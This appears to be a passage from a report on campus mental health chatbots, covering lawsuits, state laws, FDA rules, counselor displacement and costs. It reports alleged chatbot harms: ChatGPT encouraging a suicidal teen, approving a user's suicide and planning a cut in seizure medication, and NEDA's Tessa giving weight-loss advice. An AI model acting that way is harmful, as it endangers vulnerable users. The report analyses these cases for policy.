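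Malpractice is a claim against a licensed professional. The client has to show that a professional relationship existed and, usually through expert testimony, that the professional fell below the standards of the field. A chatbot has no license, so no professional standard applies to it. Some plaintiffs instead use the missing license against the company. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

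Product liability covers products, not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains in arguing for extending it to social media. Counseling is clearly a service, but software that converses like a counselor has features of both. Slides from George Mason University (2026) note that some people call the rules for products "highly punitive", which explains why companies resist having their software classed as a product. A company that avoids that classification can still be liable for negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

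### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that she alleged the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and the app did not respond adequately when her son mentioned self-harm. She also complained about characters labeled, for example, "Psychologist" and "Therapist", though she did not allege that he believed they were licensed.

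In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages or its characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, but Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that point.

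Conway's reasoning on duty could matter more to students. Garcia could not show that the company had the kind of custody a hospital has over a patient. But Conway found it enough that, on the facts alleged, the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it. Under this reasoning, a chatbot company can owe a duty to a student it knows nothing about, whereas a Massachusetts university's duty depends on what it knows about the particular student.

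The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available at the time. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. No jury heard the evidence, and other courts do not have to follow Conway's ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

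### Raine, Shamblin and the California cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died. According to TechSpot, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and encouraged him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of the program, in part because its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

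The maker of a campus wellness chatbot would struggle to argue that students misused it by describing their distress, because the maker invites them to do so. OpenAI has a stronger misuse defense because it sells ChatGPT for any purpose, but that defense weakens as more people openly use ChatGPT for emotional support and OpenAI writes safeguards for them.

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas A&M graduate, was more like the students this report concerns. His parents sued OpenAI in November 2025. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, summarizes their allegation that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. They allege that when he wrote at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT answered with an approving farewell. After the Raine suit, OpenAI added parental controls and alerts to parents about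 teenagers in distress. These measures would not have helped Shamblin, and they do not help most university students, who are adults.

The Shamblin and Raine families both claim strict product liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. The Shamblins also claim negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. They cite California's criminal laws against manslaughter and assisting suicide. Theirs was the only one of the first eight suits to invoke manslaughter.

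A California judge coordinated these suits with ten others in February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and Adam Raine's father opposed it. Coordination avoids repeated questioning of the same witnesses, but it also put the Raine case, the oldest, on hold while the court assigned a new judge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August and that Microsoft is also a defendant.

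By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and the families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who also began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father alleges that it acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death. In both families' accounts, a chatbot used for homework gradually became a confidant, and many university students would come to confide in one the same way.

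The plaintiffs' petition lists features of ChatGPT that they consider defective, including lasting memory of intimate details, humanlike empathy, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and availability at all hours. Several of these, such as memory and constant availability, are selling points for campus chatbots. If a jury accepted the whole list, vendors would have to show they had combined the same features with adequate protection. However, the first eight suits all concern GPT-4o, and newer models respond better to suicidal users in tests, so a verdict against GPT-4o would not mean that every later model is defective.

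*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. In another suit, Texas alleges that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Consumer protection claims usually concern how a company describes and sells its product, so a campus vendor that advertised a "safe" chatbot without evidence could face one even if no student was hurt.

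A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The case raises the question in *Tarasoff*, whether someone who hears of a threat must protect the victim.

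### The vendor, the model company and the counselor

The vendor of a campus chatbot is the most natural target for a product liability claim because the vendor decides how the chatbot responds to a crisis. It also has to add its own safeguards to any model it builds on.

The model company is like a parts supplier. A supplier of a sound part is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product, but it can be if it substantially helped to integrate the part. In *Garcia*, Conway mentioned an earlier case in which a company had helped to design a car's seats but was not liable for the finished car. She let the claim against Google continue because Garcia alleged that Google was much more involved, including by providing technical infrastructure that Character.AI needed to work. A company that sells the same model to thousands of developers looks more like the seat maker. A family would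 have a better case against it if its engineers had helped a vendor adapt the model for distressed students.

A counselor can commit malpractice by recommending a chatbot. The risk is small if the counselor only lists it on a web page with other resources, and greater if the counselor assigns it to a client. If a counselor sees a student soon after a suicide attempt, has no opening for two weeks and tells the student to use the chatbot until then, a court would ask what a competent counselor would have done. The family's expert could point out that trials of such programs usually exclude people at high risk of suicide, so there was little evidence that the program was suitable for this client. The counselor would have a stronger defense if they had checked the evidence for the product, made a safety plan with the student and explained whether anyone reads the conversations.

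Employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the university would usually pay for the counselor's mistake. A public university may have partial immunity under state law.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

The contract between a university and a vendor determines which of them ultimately pays. It cannot stop a student's family from suing either one, because the family never signed it. The most important term is the indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A university would want the vendor to cover claims about the chatbot's design and replies. The vendor will want the university to take responsibility for anything university staff do, such as ignoring alerts. Many public universities cannot legally indemnify a vendor in return.

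An indemnity is worth little if another clause caps it. Software contracts often limit the vendor's total liability to the fees for the past year. If a university pays $30,000 a year and a family wins $2 million from it over a fault in the chatbot, the capped indemnity leaves

$2,000,000 − $30,000 = $1,970,000

for the university or its insurer. Universities can negotiate a higher cap for deaths and injuries, but they should also ask for proof of insurance, because a small start-up may be unable to pay what it has promised.

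The contract should also state who acts on an alert. If the vendor and the university each assume that the other reads alerts at night, nobody may read them. Dividing this work clearly protects students and budgets, and leaves less to dispute in court.

### Four state laws from 2025

Lawsuits come after somebody has been hurt, but in 2025 several states also began to regulate chatbots in advance. Illinois and Nevada restrict what an AI may do, while Utah and California mostly regulate how companies offer it.

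| Act | Main rules | Main exemptions | A campus "wellness coach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Only licensed people may provide therapy, and they may use AI only for supporting tasks | Religious counseling, peer support, public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy | Uncertain, and riskier the more it resembles treatment |
| Nevada, AB 406 | No AI that claims to provide professional mental health care or has programming specifically for it | Self-help materials, administrative tools for clinicians | Probably allowed if it stays within self-help |
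| Utah, HB 452 | Mental health chatbots must identify themselves as AI, with limits on advertising and on selling users' data | Programs with only scripted content, tools that only connect people to a human therapist | Probably covered if it is generative, and allowed if it complies |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a published procedure for suicidal users and must not pass as human | Customer service and productivity tools, many video game characters | Covered if it meets social needs through a continuing relationship |

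The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has the widest reach. It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health, and the word "improve" could cover nearly any wellness product. A chatbot that only directs students to campus services, as Furman describes its own, is probably safe. One that takes a student through cognitive restructuring for low mood is much more likely to fall under the ban, even if it opens with a disclaimer that it is not therapy.

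The exemption for self-help may not protect a campus chatbot either. It applies to materials "available to the public", and a chatbot behind a university login is available only to students. The university could argue that the ban doesn't cover its chatbot for the same reason, since the act bans offering therapy "to the public". A court could also decide that students are part of the public for both purposes. The outcome would then depend on whether the chatbot purports to offer therapy.

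Illinois is even stricter with counselors. A licensed professional may use AI for scheduling, billing, records and referral lists, but may not let it make unreviewed treatment recommendations or communicate therapeutically with clients. Assigning chatbot exercises between sessions would therefore be very risky. A counselor who wants software to transcribe sessions must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's specific consent, which a general terms-of-use agreement does not provide.

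The Illinois act also bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this could stop a counseling center from using a classifier that alerts staff to suicidal messages. Legislators probably had in mind software that replaces a clinician's judgment, but the act makes no exception for emergencies. The chatbot with the least legal risk for a center might therefore be one that nobody monitors, even though the law is meant to promote safety.

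The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The act does not specify whether a chatbot with many users commits one violation or many. If the state counted each of the 272 regular users in the earlier example as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $2.72 million, compared with a license fee of $30,000. A fine that large is unlikely, because a state agency sets the amount after a hearing and considers the harm done, but most university lawyers would still take the risk into account.

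Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do a school counselor's mental health work, but this part of the act doesn't cover universities. Nevada clinicians can use AI for administrative work but not to treat clients directly. A campus coaching chatbot that teaches breathing exercises probably counts as self-help, but a vendor would break the law just by advertising it as "your AI therapist."

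Utah permits AI mental health chatbots under certain conditions. The chatbot must tell users it is not human before they first use it, when they return after more than a week, and whenever they ask. Companies generally may not sell or share users' identifiable health information. They can gain some legal protection by filing a detailed safety policy with the state that includes how licensed therapists took part in development. Utah's law would probably cover Wayhaven, a generative coach, but not a fully scripted chatbot like the first version of Dartmouth's. Treating the two differently makes sense as a response to unpredictable replies, but less sense for privacy, since students can type the same private information into either.

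California's law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. A coach with a name, a personality and a memory could qualify. Operators of these chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the Illinois act has no such provision. Users the operator knows are minors, such as a 17-year-old first-year student, get extra protections.

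### Wellness product or medical device

A chatbot that complies with these state laws may still need approval as a medical device under U.S. federal law, depending mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software is a device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease is exempt, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also doesn't enforce its device rules for most low-risk wellness products. A chatbot that claims to treat major depression is therefore making a medical claim, even if it teaches the same exercises as a wellness chatbot that claims to help students manage stress.

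This gives vendors an incentive to promise less than their research suggests. Most measure success by symptoms of depression and anxiety but sell the product as a wellness tool. Even if a product carries a disclaimer, the FDA can also consider its advertising and how the company expects people to use it.

Woebot, one of the most heavily studied chatbots, closed its app on June 30, 2025. Alison Darcy, the company's founder, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said the agency had not worked out how to regulate the language models the company wanted to use. Woebot had wanted to sell a medical version of its scripted program, and in 2021 the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression a designation that speeds up review, but it never reached the market. Meanwhile, general-purpose chatbots, which had not sought such approval, kept growing.

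On November 6, 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorized. Members considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with depression, then harder cases, such as a version available without a prescription. They saw a possible benefit for people who cannot get therapy, but wanted good trials, a plan for suicidal users, human involvement and monitoring after release. The committee only advises the FDA, so the meeting did not change any rules.

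The FDA's next steps mostly made things easier for companies. In December 2025 it announced a pilot program that lets some makers of digital devices, including ones for depression and anxiety, collect evidence while people use the devices, before full authorization. The pilot is tied to a payment model for Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, so it will do little for campuses. In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance but kept the basic distinction between promoting health and treating disease.

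Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under the guidance, whether a product is a medical device depends on its purpose and how much its software does. A digital leaflet about anxiety is unlikely to be a device, but a program that analyzes a person's answers and adapts treatment to them probably is. Generative well-being chatbots are hard to classify because their makers say they don't provide treatment, yet the software responds individually to whatever a user describes. Ash's maker withdrew it from the UK because of that uncertainty.

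### Professional guidance

Professional bodies have been cautious without rejecting chatbots entirely. In its 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association told the public not to rely on generative chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, and called for laws to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It also encouraged clinicians to ask patients about their AI use. A campus counselor could add that question to the intake form to learn whether a client already spends hours a night with ChatGPT.

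The American Counseling Association, to which many campus counselors belong, has published similar recommendations. It advises clients to discuss their use of AI with their counselor, and not to use it in a crisis or to diagnose themselves. An expert witness in a malpractice case could cite guidance like this as evidence of what competent counselors do, although it is not law. A counselor who follows it can still recommend a chatbot for practicing a skill, as long as the client knows the chatbot's limits.

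### Do strict rules push students toward ChatGPT?

The first argument for a ban is accountability. A state can require training before a counselor sees clients, and it can discipline a counselor who harms one. A student has no comparable way to judge a chatbot, and the lawsuits show that establishing responsibility after a death takes a long time. Illinois also had a stated aim of protecting the jobs of its behavioral health providers, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). That could also benefit students if it keeps a university from replacing counselors with cheaper software.

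Critics object that a ban mostly affects companies that say they work on mental health. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT is for general use, and a student in Chicago can still ask it about a panic attack. Slingshot, which blocked its chatbot Ash in Illinois, made this argument to its users there. The company has an interest in opposing bans, but the survey it ran after withdrawing Ash from Britain gives the argument some support, since more former users had turned mainly to general-purpose AI than to professionals.

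The objection would be stronger if purpose-built chatbots were clearly better. They seem to respond more safely to suicidal messages in some tests, but ChatMind had no clear advantage over ChatGPT in relieving symptoms. Few students use campus chatbots regularly, so a ban would send only a small number elsewhere. A ban could do more harm by discouraging research. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited exemption for genuine clinical research. Without it, a university there might hesitate to run trials that could show whether its chatbot is safe.

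For a university, requirements like those in Utah and California seem easier to defend on current evidence than a ban like the one in Illinois. Rules that require chatbots to be identified as AI, protect what students type and require a proper response to suicidal messages address known dangers. Unlike a ban, they don't depend on human help being available instead. They protect students best when they also cover general-purpose chatbots, where most of these conversations take place. California's definition may be broad enough to include ChatGPT, but Utah's covers only chatbots that people would reasonably expect to help with mental health.

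## Whether chatbots replace human counseling or extend it

Illinois banned AI therapy partly to protect the jobs of human providers, and Dartmouth's student senators had a similar worry about Evergreen. Universities that offer chatbots usually answer that the software replaces nobody. The two sides often mean different things by replacement. A chatbot displaces counseling when its use reduces the human counseling that students seek or universities supply, and it extends counseling when its use adds help without that reduction. Displacement can occur for a single student, in a center's schedule or in a university's budget, and any one of these can happen without the others.

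### Three levels of displacement

A chatbot displaces counseling when a student uses it instead of seeing a counselor they would otherwise have seen. The best evidence would come from offering a chatbot to a random half of a large group of students and comparing the two halves' appointment records a year later. The fall in the share of Kai users who planned to seek therapy is weaker evidence because it measures intentions. A one-time survey is weaker still, so RAND's finding that chatbot users were more likely to have talked to a physician about their mental health fits either displacement or extension.

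A shortage of counselors may also cause chatbot use. Kieran Phelan, a senior tutor at the University of Nottingham, argues this in *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), published by HEPI, a British higher education think tank. He writes that when students face long waits or can't fit appointments around their jobs, they look for help online, outside the university's services. A survey that found many chatbot users and few counseling clients on the same campus would therefore not show whether chatbots had drawn students away from counseling or students had turned to chatbots because counseling was hard to get.

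At the second level, the counseling center offers fewer human hours. This is easier to measure, because many American centers already report their weekly clinical hours to the Center for Collegiate Mental Health. A drop after a center introduces a chatbot would suggest replacement, but staff departures could also cause it, since a quarter of clinical positions turn over each year. A researcher would need to compare the center with similar ones that had no chatbot.

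At the third level, a university does not fund counseling posts it would otherwise have funded. This is hard to observe because nobody loses a job and no student loses an appointment. Evidence would come from hiring plans and budget requests written before the university bought the chatbot, or from comparing staffing over several years at similar universities with and without chatbots.

A waiting list changes what the first level means. If a student at the front of the queue settles for a chatbot, the next student takes the appointment, and the counselors work as many hours as before. The chatbot changes who gets counseling, but only the center or the university can change how much the center provides.

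The same chatbot can therefore extend help at the first level and displace it at the third. Suppose that a university has eight counselors, who each see 93 students a year, and plans to hire two more. It buys a chatbot, and 800 students use it regularly. All 744 of the center's clients keep coming, and most of the chatbot's users would never have made an appointment. A survey of students would find almost pure extension. The budget committee then looks at the 800 users, concludes that the university has dealt with the problem, and drops the two new posts:

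students who would have seen a counselor but now do not = 2 × 93 = 186

Nobody can identify these 186 students, because they never had appointments to lose. The university could still truthfully say that the chatbot had not replaced any existing service. Students as a group might be better off if the chatbot helps its 800 users enough, but the committee would have to compare the two benefits to know.

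### A longer waiting list at the University of the Western Cape

The University of the Western Cape has offered the chatbot Wysa since September 2023, and its waiting list for therapy is now longer than before. The university has more than 25,000 students, many of them from poor households and the first in their families to attend university. EDUCAUSE reports that some come from families who regard mental illness as witchcraft or as something that only happens to white people.

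The university had a long waiting list for counseling before it introduced a chatbot. Laetitia Permall, who directs the student support center, said that after the pandemic staff were encouraging students to seek help but could not respond when they did. A new policy in 2021 let the center expand to five full-time and three part-time counselors. The center also brought in a traditional healer who is a social worker, placed mental health practitioners in each academic faculty, and found a partner to run a 24-hour phone line. The university still could not see everyone who asked for help.

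Wysa was Matete Madiba's proposal when she arrived as deputy vice-chancellor in 2023. The university presented it to students as a "confidential companion" rather than a virtual therapist, and more than 5,000 students and 450 employees have used it. By April 2025, according to Khan and colleagues, users had averaged 7.1 sessions of about 26 minutes each. For the 4,871 people who had used it by then, that comes to

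4,871 × 7.1 × 25.86 / 60 = about 14,900 hours

If the part-time counselors work half-time and everyone at the center sees clients for 24 hours a week, the center could have offered about 9,400 hours of counseling over the 60 working weeks in the same period. People at the university probably spent more time with Wysa than with the center's counselors. An hour with a chatbot isn't worth an hour with a counselor, and some of Wysa's hours may be time when the app was open but not in use, but people at the university still used Wysa far more than Furman's students used Wayhaven.

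Permall calls the longer waiting list "a happy problem" because she thinks the app has made students more aware of mental health and more willing to ask for help. Nathan Kayser, a coordinator at the center, says students now use the chatbot before going to therapy. One student told him the chatbot had taught them the words to talk about their mental health.

As in the earlier waiting-list example, a fairly small rise in requests for counseling can outweigh the requests the chatbot diverts. At the American average of 93 clients per full-time counselor, the center's equivalent of 6.5 counselors could see roughly 600 students a year, or 2.4% of the student body. If one in twenty of the 5,000 student users went on to ask for counseling within a year, they would add 250 students, about 40% of what the center can handle.

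But a longer list does not prove that Wysa sent more students to counseling. The list might have grown because more students enrolled, the 2021 policy was still raising awareness, or a counselor was on leave. EDUCAUSE doesn't give the list's length before or after. The list could also have grown even if Wysa replaced counseling for some students. If Wysa persuaded 300 students to seek counseling and met the needs of 100 others who would have come anyway, the center would see only a net increase of 200.

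The staff's explanation would be much more convincing if a similar South African university without Wysa had a stable list over the same years. Researchers compared services in this way to measure the Limbic intake chatbot's effect on referrals in England. Without such a comparison, the center could ask each new client whether they had used Wysa and whether it influenced their decision to come. Some would credit the app for a decision they would have made anyway, but the answers would at least show how many had used it.

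Khan and colleagues had no comparison group either. They surveyed 325 volunteers, most of whom found the app useful, and examined usage totals. Of the 2,087 users who filled in the depression questionnaire, 50.8% (about 1,060 people) screened positive, more than the center could see in a year by the estimate above. The center could not have counseled all of them, whether or not they used Wysa, so the chatbot must have reached many people who would have had no place there.

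The case is less informative at the other two levels. The university expanded its counseling staff before it introduced Wysa, and there is no report that it has since reduced their hours. It is unknown whether it would have hired more counselors without the chatbot. Kayser says a university relying only on its counselors "will always fail", which is realistic when a center can see 2.4% of students, but a finance office could use the same claim to justify not hiring a ninth counselor.

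### The helpline and the chatbot Tessa

The best-documented case of an organization closing a human service while promoting a chatbot comes from outside higher education. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, had run a helpline for more than 20 years. A handful of paid staff and 90 to 165 volunteers answered calls, texts and online messages, and nearly 70,000 people used the service in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. On a call on March 31, 2023, NEDA told the staff it would lay them off in June, and its board chair said he expected a transition to Tessa, a chatbot, around June 1.

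NEDA's leaders gave several reasons. Contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic, and many people were suicidal or suffering abuse, crises the volunteers were not trained to handle. New reporting requirements had increased the organization's legal risk and insurance premiums. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, called such waits "frankly unacceptable". She said people in crisis should contact the 988 lifeline instead.

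The helpline workers gave a different explanation. They had just voted four to none to form a union, according to *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), a record from the federal labor board (NLRB). Four days after they notified NEDA that the result was official, they learned they would lose their jobs. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), Abbie Harper, one of the workers, called this "union busting, plain and simple" and wrote that they had asked for adequate staffing, continuing training and chances of promotion, but not for more money. NEDA denied that the union had influenced its decision. The labor board never ruled on this because it approved the withdrawal of two charges against NEDA, an earlier one on May 31, 2023, and the one recorded in NLRB's *NEDA* (2023).

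Both sides agreed that the helpline was overloaded, but the workers wanted to add people and NEDA wanted to close it. In June 2023, NEDA said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been "two separate decisions" that had become confused, and that it had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. But in a March email to volunteers, NEDA had announced both together, describing a "pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology". If rising insurance costs would have closed the helpline anyway, Tessa did not cause the closure, but it gave NEDA something to offer in the helpline's place, which may have made the decision easier to make and defend.

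Tessa's designers had intended it to extend human counseling. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who also worked on the 26-college trial of a coached self-help program, led the team that built it for the roughly 80% of people with eating disorders who never get treatment. It was a rule-based chatbot that took users through a several-week course on body image. In a small study, college students who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than a comparison group, and the difference remained six months later. Fitzsimmons-Craft said it was not an open-ended tool that would listen to people as the helpline had. The study therefore supported using Tessa as a prevention course, but not as a replacement for the helpline.

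The version of Tessa that NEDA promoted also differed slightly from the one researchers had studied. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative question-and-answer feature in 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA said it did not know about the change and would not have approved it, while Cass's founder said the contract covered it. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon gave her weight-loss tips and recommended a daily calorie deficit. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

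In October 2022, the director of another eating disorders organization had already sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass said this advice came from the scripted part of the program, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Her team had also published examples of the scripted version going wrong, including one in which Tessa congratulated a user on their hard work after they set "Don't eat" as a goal.

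By the beginning of June, people who would have contacted NEDA had neither the helpline nor the chatbot. A university could avoid this by keeping a human service open until its replacement has done the same job safely for some time. Its contract could also bar the vendor from changing how the chatbot generates replies without the counseling center's approval. Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, wondered why NEDA couldn't have both, with a chatbot screening people at any hour and humans offering connection.

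### Whether universities have cut counselors for chatbots

There is no documented case of a university that cut or froze counseling posts and bought a mental health chatbot to do the work. Some universities have replaced their own counselors with people supplied by outside companies.

The University of Stirling, in Scotland, is the closest recent example. Brig's *University replaces in-house counselling services with external 24/7 helpline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the university stopped offering in-house counseling and told students to call a line run by Spectrum.Life. Students can call at any hour, as often as they like, and will always reach a qualified counselor or psychotherapist, but they cannot build a longer-term relationship with one. Rachel Jones, director of student services, said that some students had been waiting up to three weeks for an appointment and that 40% lived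 at least 20 kilometers from campus. She also said the university would never make such a decision for financial reasons alone. The university was short of money, however, and STV News' *Nearly 200 staff leave university under voluntary redundancy scheme* reports that 175 Stirling staff left.

The University of Birmingham had made a similar change in 2021. According to Birmingham UCU's *Counselling provision at University outsourced* (2021), a union account, all but one of its counselors left through a voluntary severance scheme, and the university spent the money on online and phone counseling from the same company. The union objected that the new service was for "mild-moderate issues", while the departing counselors had treated students with eating disorders or childhood trauma. This would be displacement at the second level, where cheaper or more flexible human help, rather than software,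 replaces counselors. If the union's account is right, it suggests that a chatbot could do harm in the same way, by replacing staff who treated serious problems with a service for mild ones.

In 2024 the University of Bristol proposed to shrink its wellbeing service by 40%, The Bristol Cable (2024) reports. An online booking system would have replaced the team that decided which students needed help most urgently. The university later postponed the changes and ruled out further redundancies, but 11 staff had left or were leaving, and it did not plan to replace them, according to The Bristol Cable. The service was separate from counseling, and a booking system is not a chatbot, but the proposal came closer to automation than the changes at Stirling and Birmingham.

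Universities also cut staff without buying anything to replace them, and when budgets are bad enough, students can lose both counselors and digital services. The University of Vermont laid off at least eight employees from its health and wellbeing center in 2024, including cuts to counseling and psychiatry, according to VTDigger's *UVM lays off majority of Living Well health education and outreach staff* (2024). The University of Louisiana at Lafayette lost three counselors and could not replace them for a time because of a hiring freeze. The university also lacked the money to renew its contract with Uwill for remote counseling, The Vermilion (2025) reports.

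Wake Forest University, in North Carolina, bought remote therapy from TimelyCare in spring 2022 after losing five full-time clinicians. Laws reports in *UCC ends partnership with telehealth service TimelyCare* that 87% of respondents to a satisfaction survey had not used TimelyCare and that students strongly preferred to see counselors in person. The university ended the contract in July 2023 and moved the money to new in-person roles. A digital service can evidently fill a staffing gap without making it permanent, at least when the university checks how many students use it. Wake Forest now offers Wayhaven, which the university's *AI Wellness Concierge* describes as an additional way into its network of care, "not a replacement for it".

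The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because campus chatbots are recent and a university can quietly decide not to create a post without any layoffs for a student newspaper to report. The three counselors Houston added when it launched Wayhaven are evidence against displacement at the second level there, but most universities with chatbots haven't published comparable staffing figures.

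### What people and software cost

Few universities publish what they pay for chatbots or human counseling. Lone Star College, a community college system in Texas, approved $9.5 million for three years of counseling from an outside nonprofit, according to Community Impact's *Lone Star College approves mental health counseling service program* (2025). That is about $3.2 million a year, or $40 per student if the college has roughly 80,000 students.

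Wayhaven's price is not public, but LearnWise, which sells universities a more general AI assistant, charges $2 to $20 a year per full-time student. Its assistant does not provide therapy. LearnWise's *Student Services* describes a program that directs students to wellbeing resources, offers buttons for booking counseling and passes distressed students to a person. On these figures, the software costs 5% to 50% as much per enrolled student as Lone Star's counselors.

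Cost per enrolled student doesn't show how many students get help, whether from a chatbot or another service. BetterMynd, a company that sells counseling sessions to colleges, quotes a California dean who calculated that an earlier service had cost her district about $600 a session because so few students used it. BetterMynd chose the example to promote its own pricing, but any service with a fixed annual fee costs more per user when fewer students use it.

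The earlier example of a university with 10,000 students and a $30,000 license allows a comparison with counselors. If 8% of students use the chatbot regularly, and a counselor who sees 93 students a year costs $100,000 with benefits:

chatbot: $30,000 / 800 = $37.50 per regular user

counselor: $100,000 / 93 = $1,075 per student

The $30,000 would pay for 0.3 of a counselor, who would see about 28 students. Suppose that counseling lowers their PHQ-9 scores by 3 points more than no treatment would. The total improvement, using the earlier estimates for the 272 regular chatbot users with symptoms of depression, is

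counselor: 28 × 3 = 84 points

chatbot, if its users would otherwise have had no help: 272 × 2.3 = 626 points

chatbot, if they would otherwise have used ChatGPT: 272 × 0.2 = 54 points

The chatbot does far more good for the money in the second line and somewhat less in the third. Adding up points treats a small gain for many students as equal to a large gain for a few. The comparison also leaves out crisis appointments, group sessions and the time spent answering the chatbot's alerts. My figures are invented, and a university that knew how many of its chatbot's users would otherwise have opened ChatGPT could make a much better comparison.

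The $30,000 spent on a license wouldn't pay for half a counselor, so most universities are not really choosing between a chatbot and a counselor. The greater risk at the third level is that administrators count chatbot users as students the university has already helped. In Times Higher Education, Michael Cowling and Joseph Crawford warn universities not to define success as lower costs or a lighter workload. They suggest asking instead whether the AI increases appropriate referrals to people and gets support to at-risk students sooner. By that standard, Western Cape's longer waiting list could be a good sign, as long as the students in most danger aren't waiting longer.

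### Chatbots between sessions

Some designs keep a person in charge of treatment and use the chatbot to help students practice. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, tried this in 2025 at the West University of Timișoara, Romania. Students met in small groups once a week for four weeks to learn skills from the Unified Protocol, the same form of CBT that the Japanese chatbot delivered by itself. Between meetings, they could talk to a chatbot that ran on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the protocol's main ideas included in its instructions. Students could share any conversation with their therapist, and the system would automatically pass on any they flagged as inappropriate.

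Nineteen students started and 17 finished. Their average anxiety fell from 10.2 to 7.2 on the GAD-7 (*d* = 0.71), and their well-being improved. Depression fell from 12.6 to 10.7 on the PHQ-9, but with so few students this could have been chance. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement might have come from the group sessions, the chatbot, both, or the passage of four weeks. The researchers excluded students with suicidal thoughts or a current psychiatric disorder and paid participants €10 for each session they attended.

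Tulbure and colleagues describe use of the chatbot as substantial, with the median student active on 23 of 34 days. But the median student sent only 15 messages, so many of those active days can't have included a conversation. The therapists saw little of what students wrote. At least half the students shared nothing, and one student accounted for 26 of the roughly 31 shared conversations. Human oversight that depends on students choosing to share will miss most of what they write, though some students may feel free to write it because their therapists won't see it.

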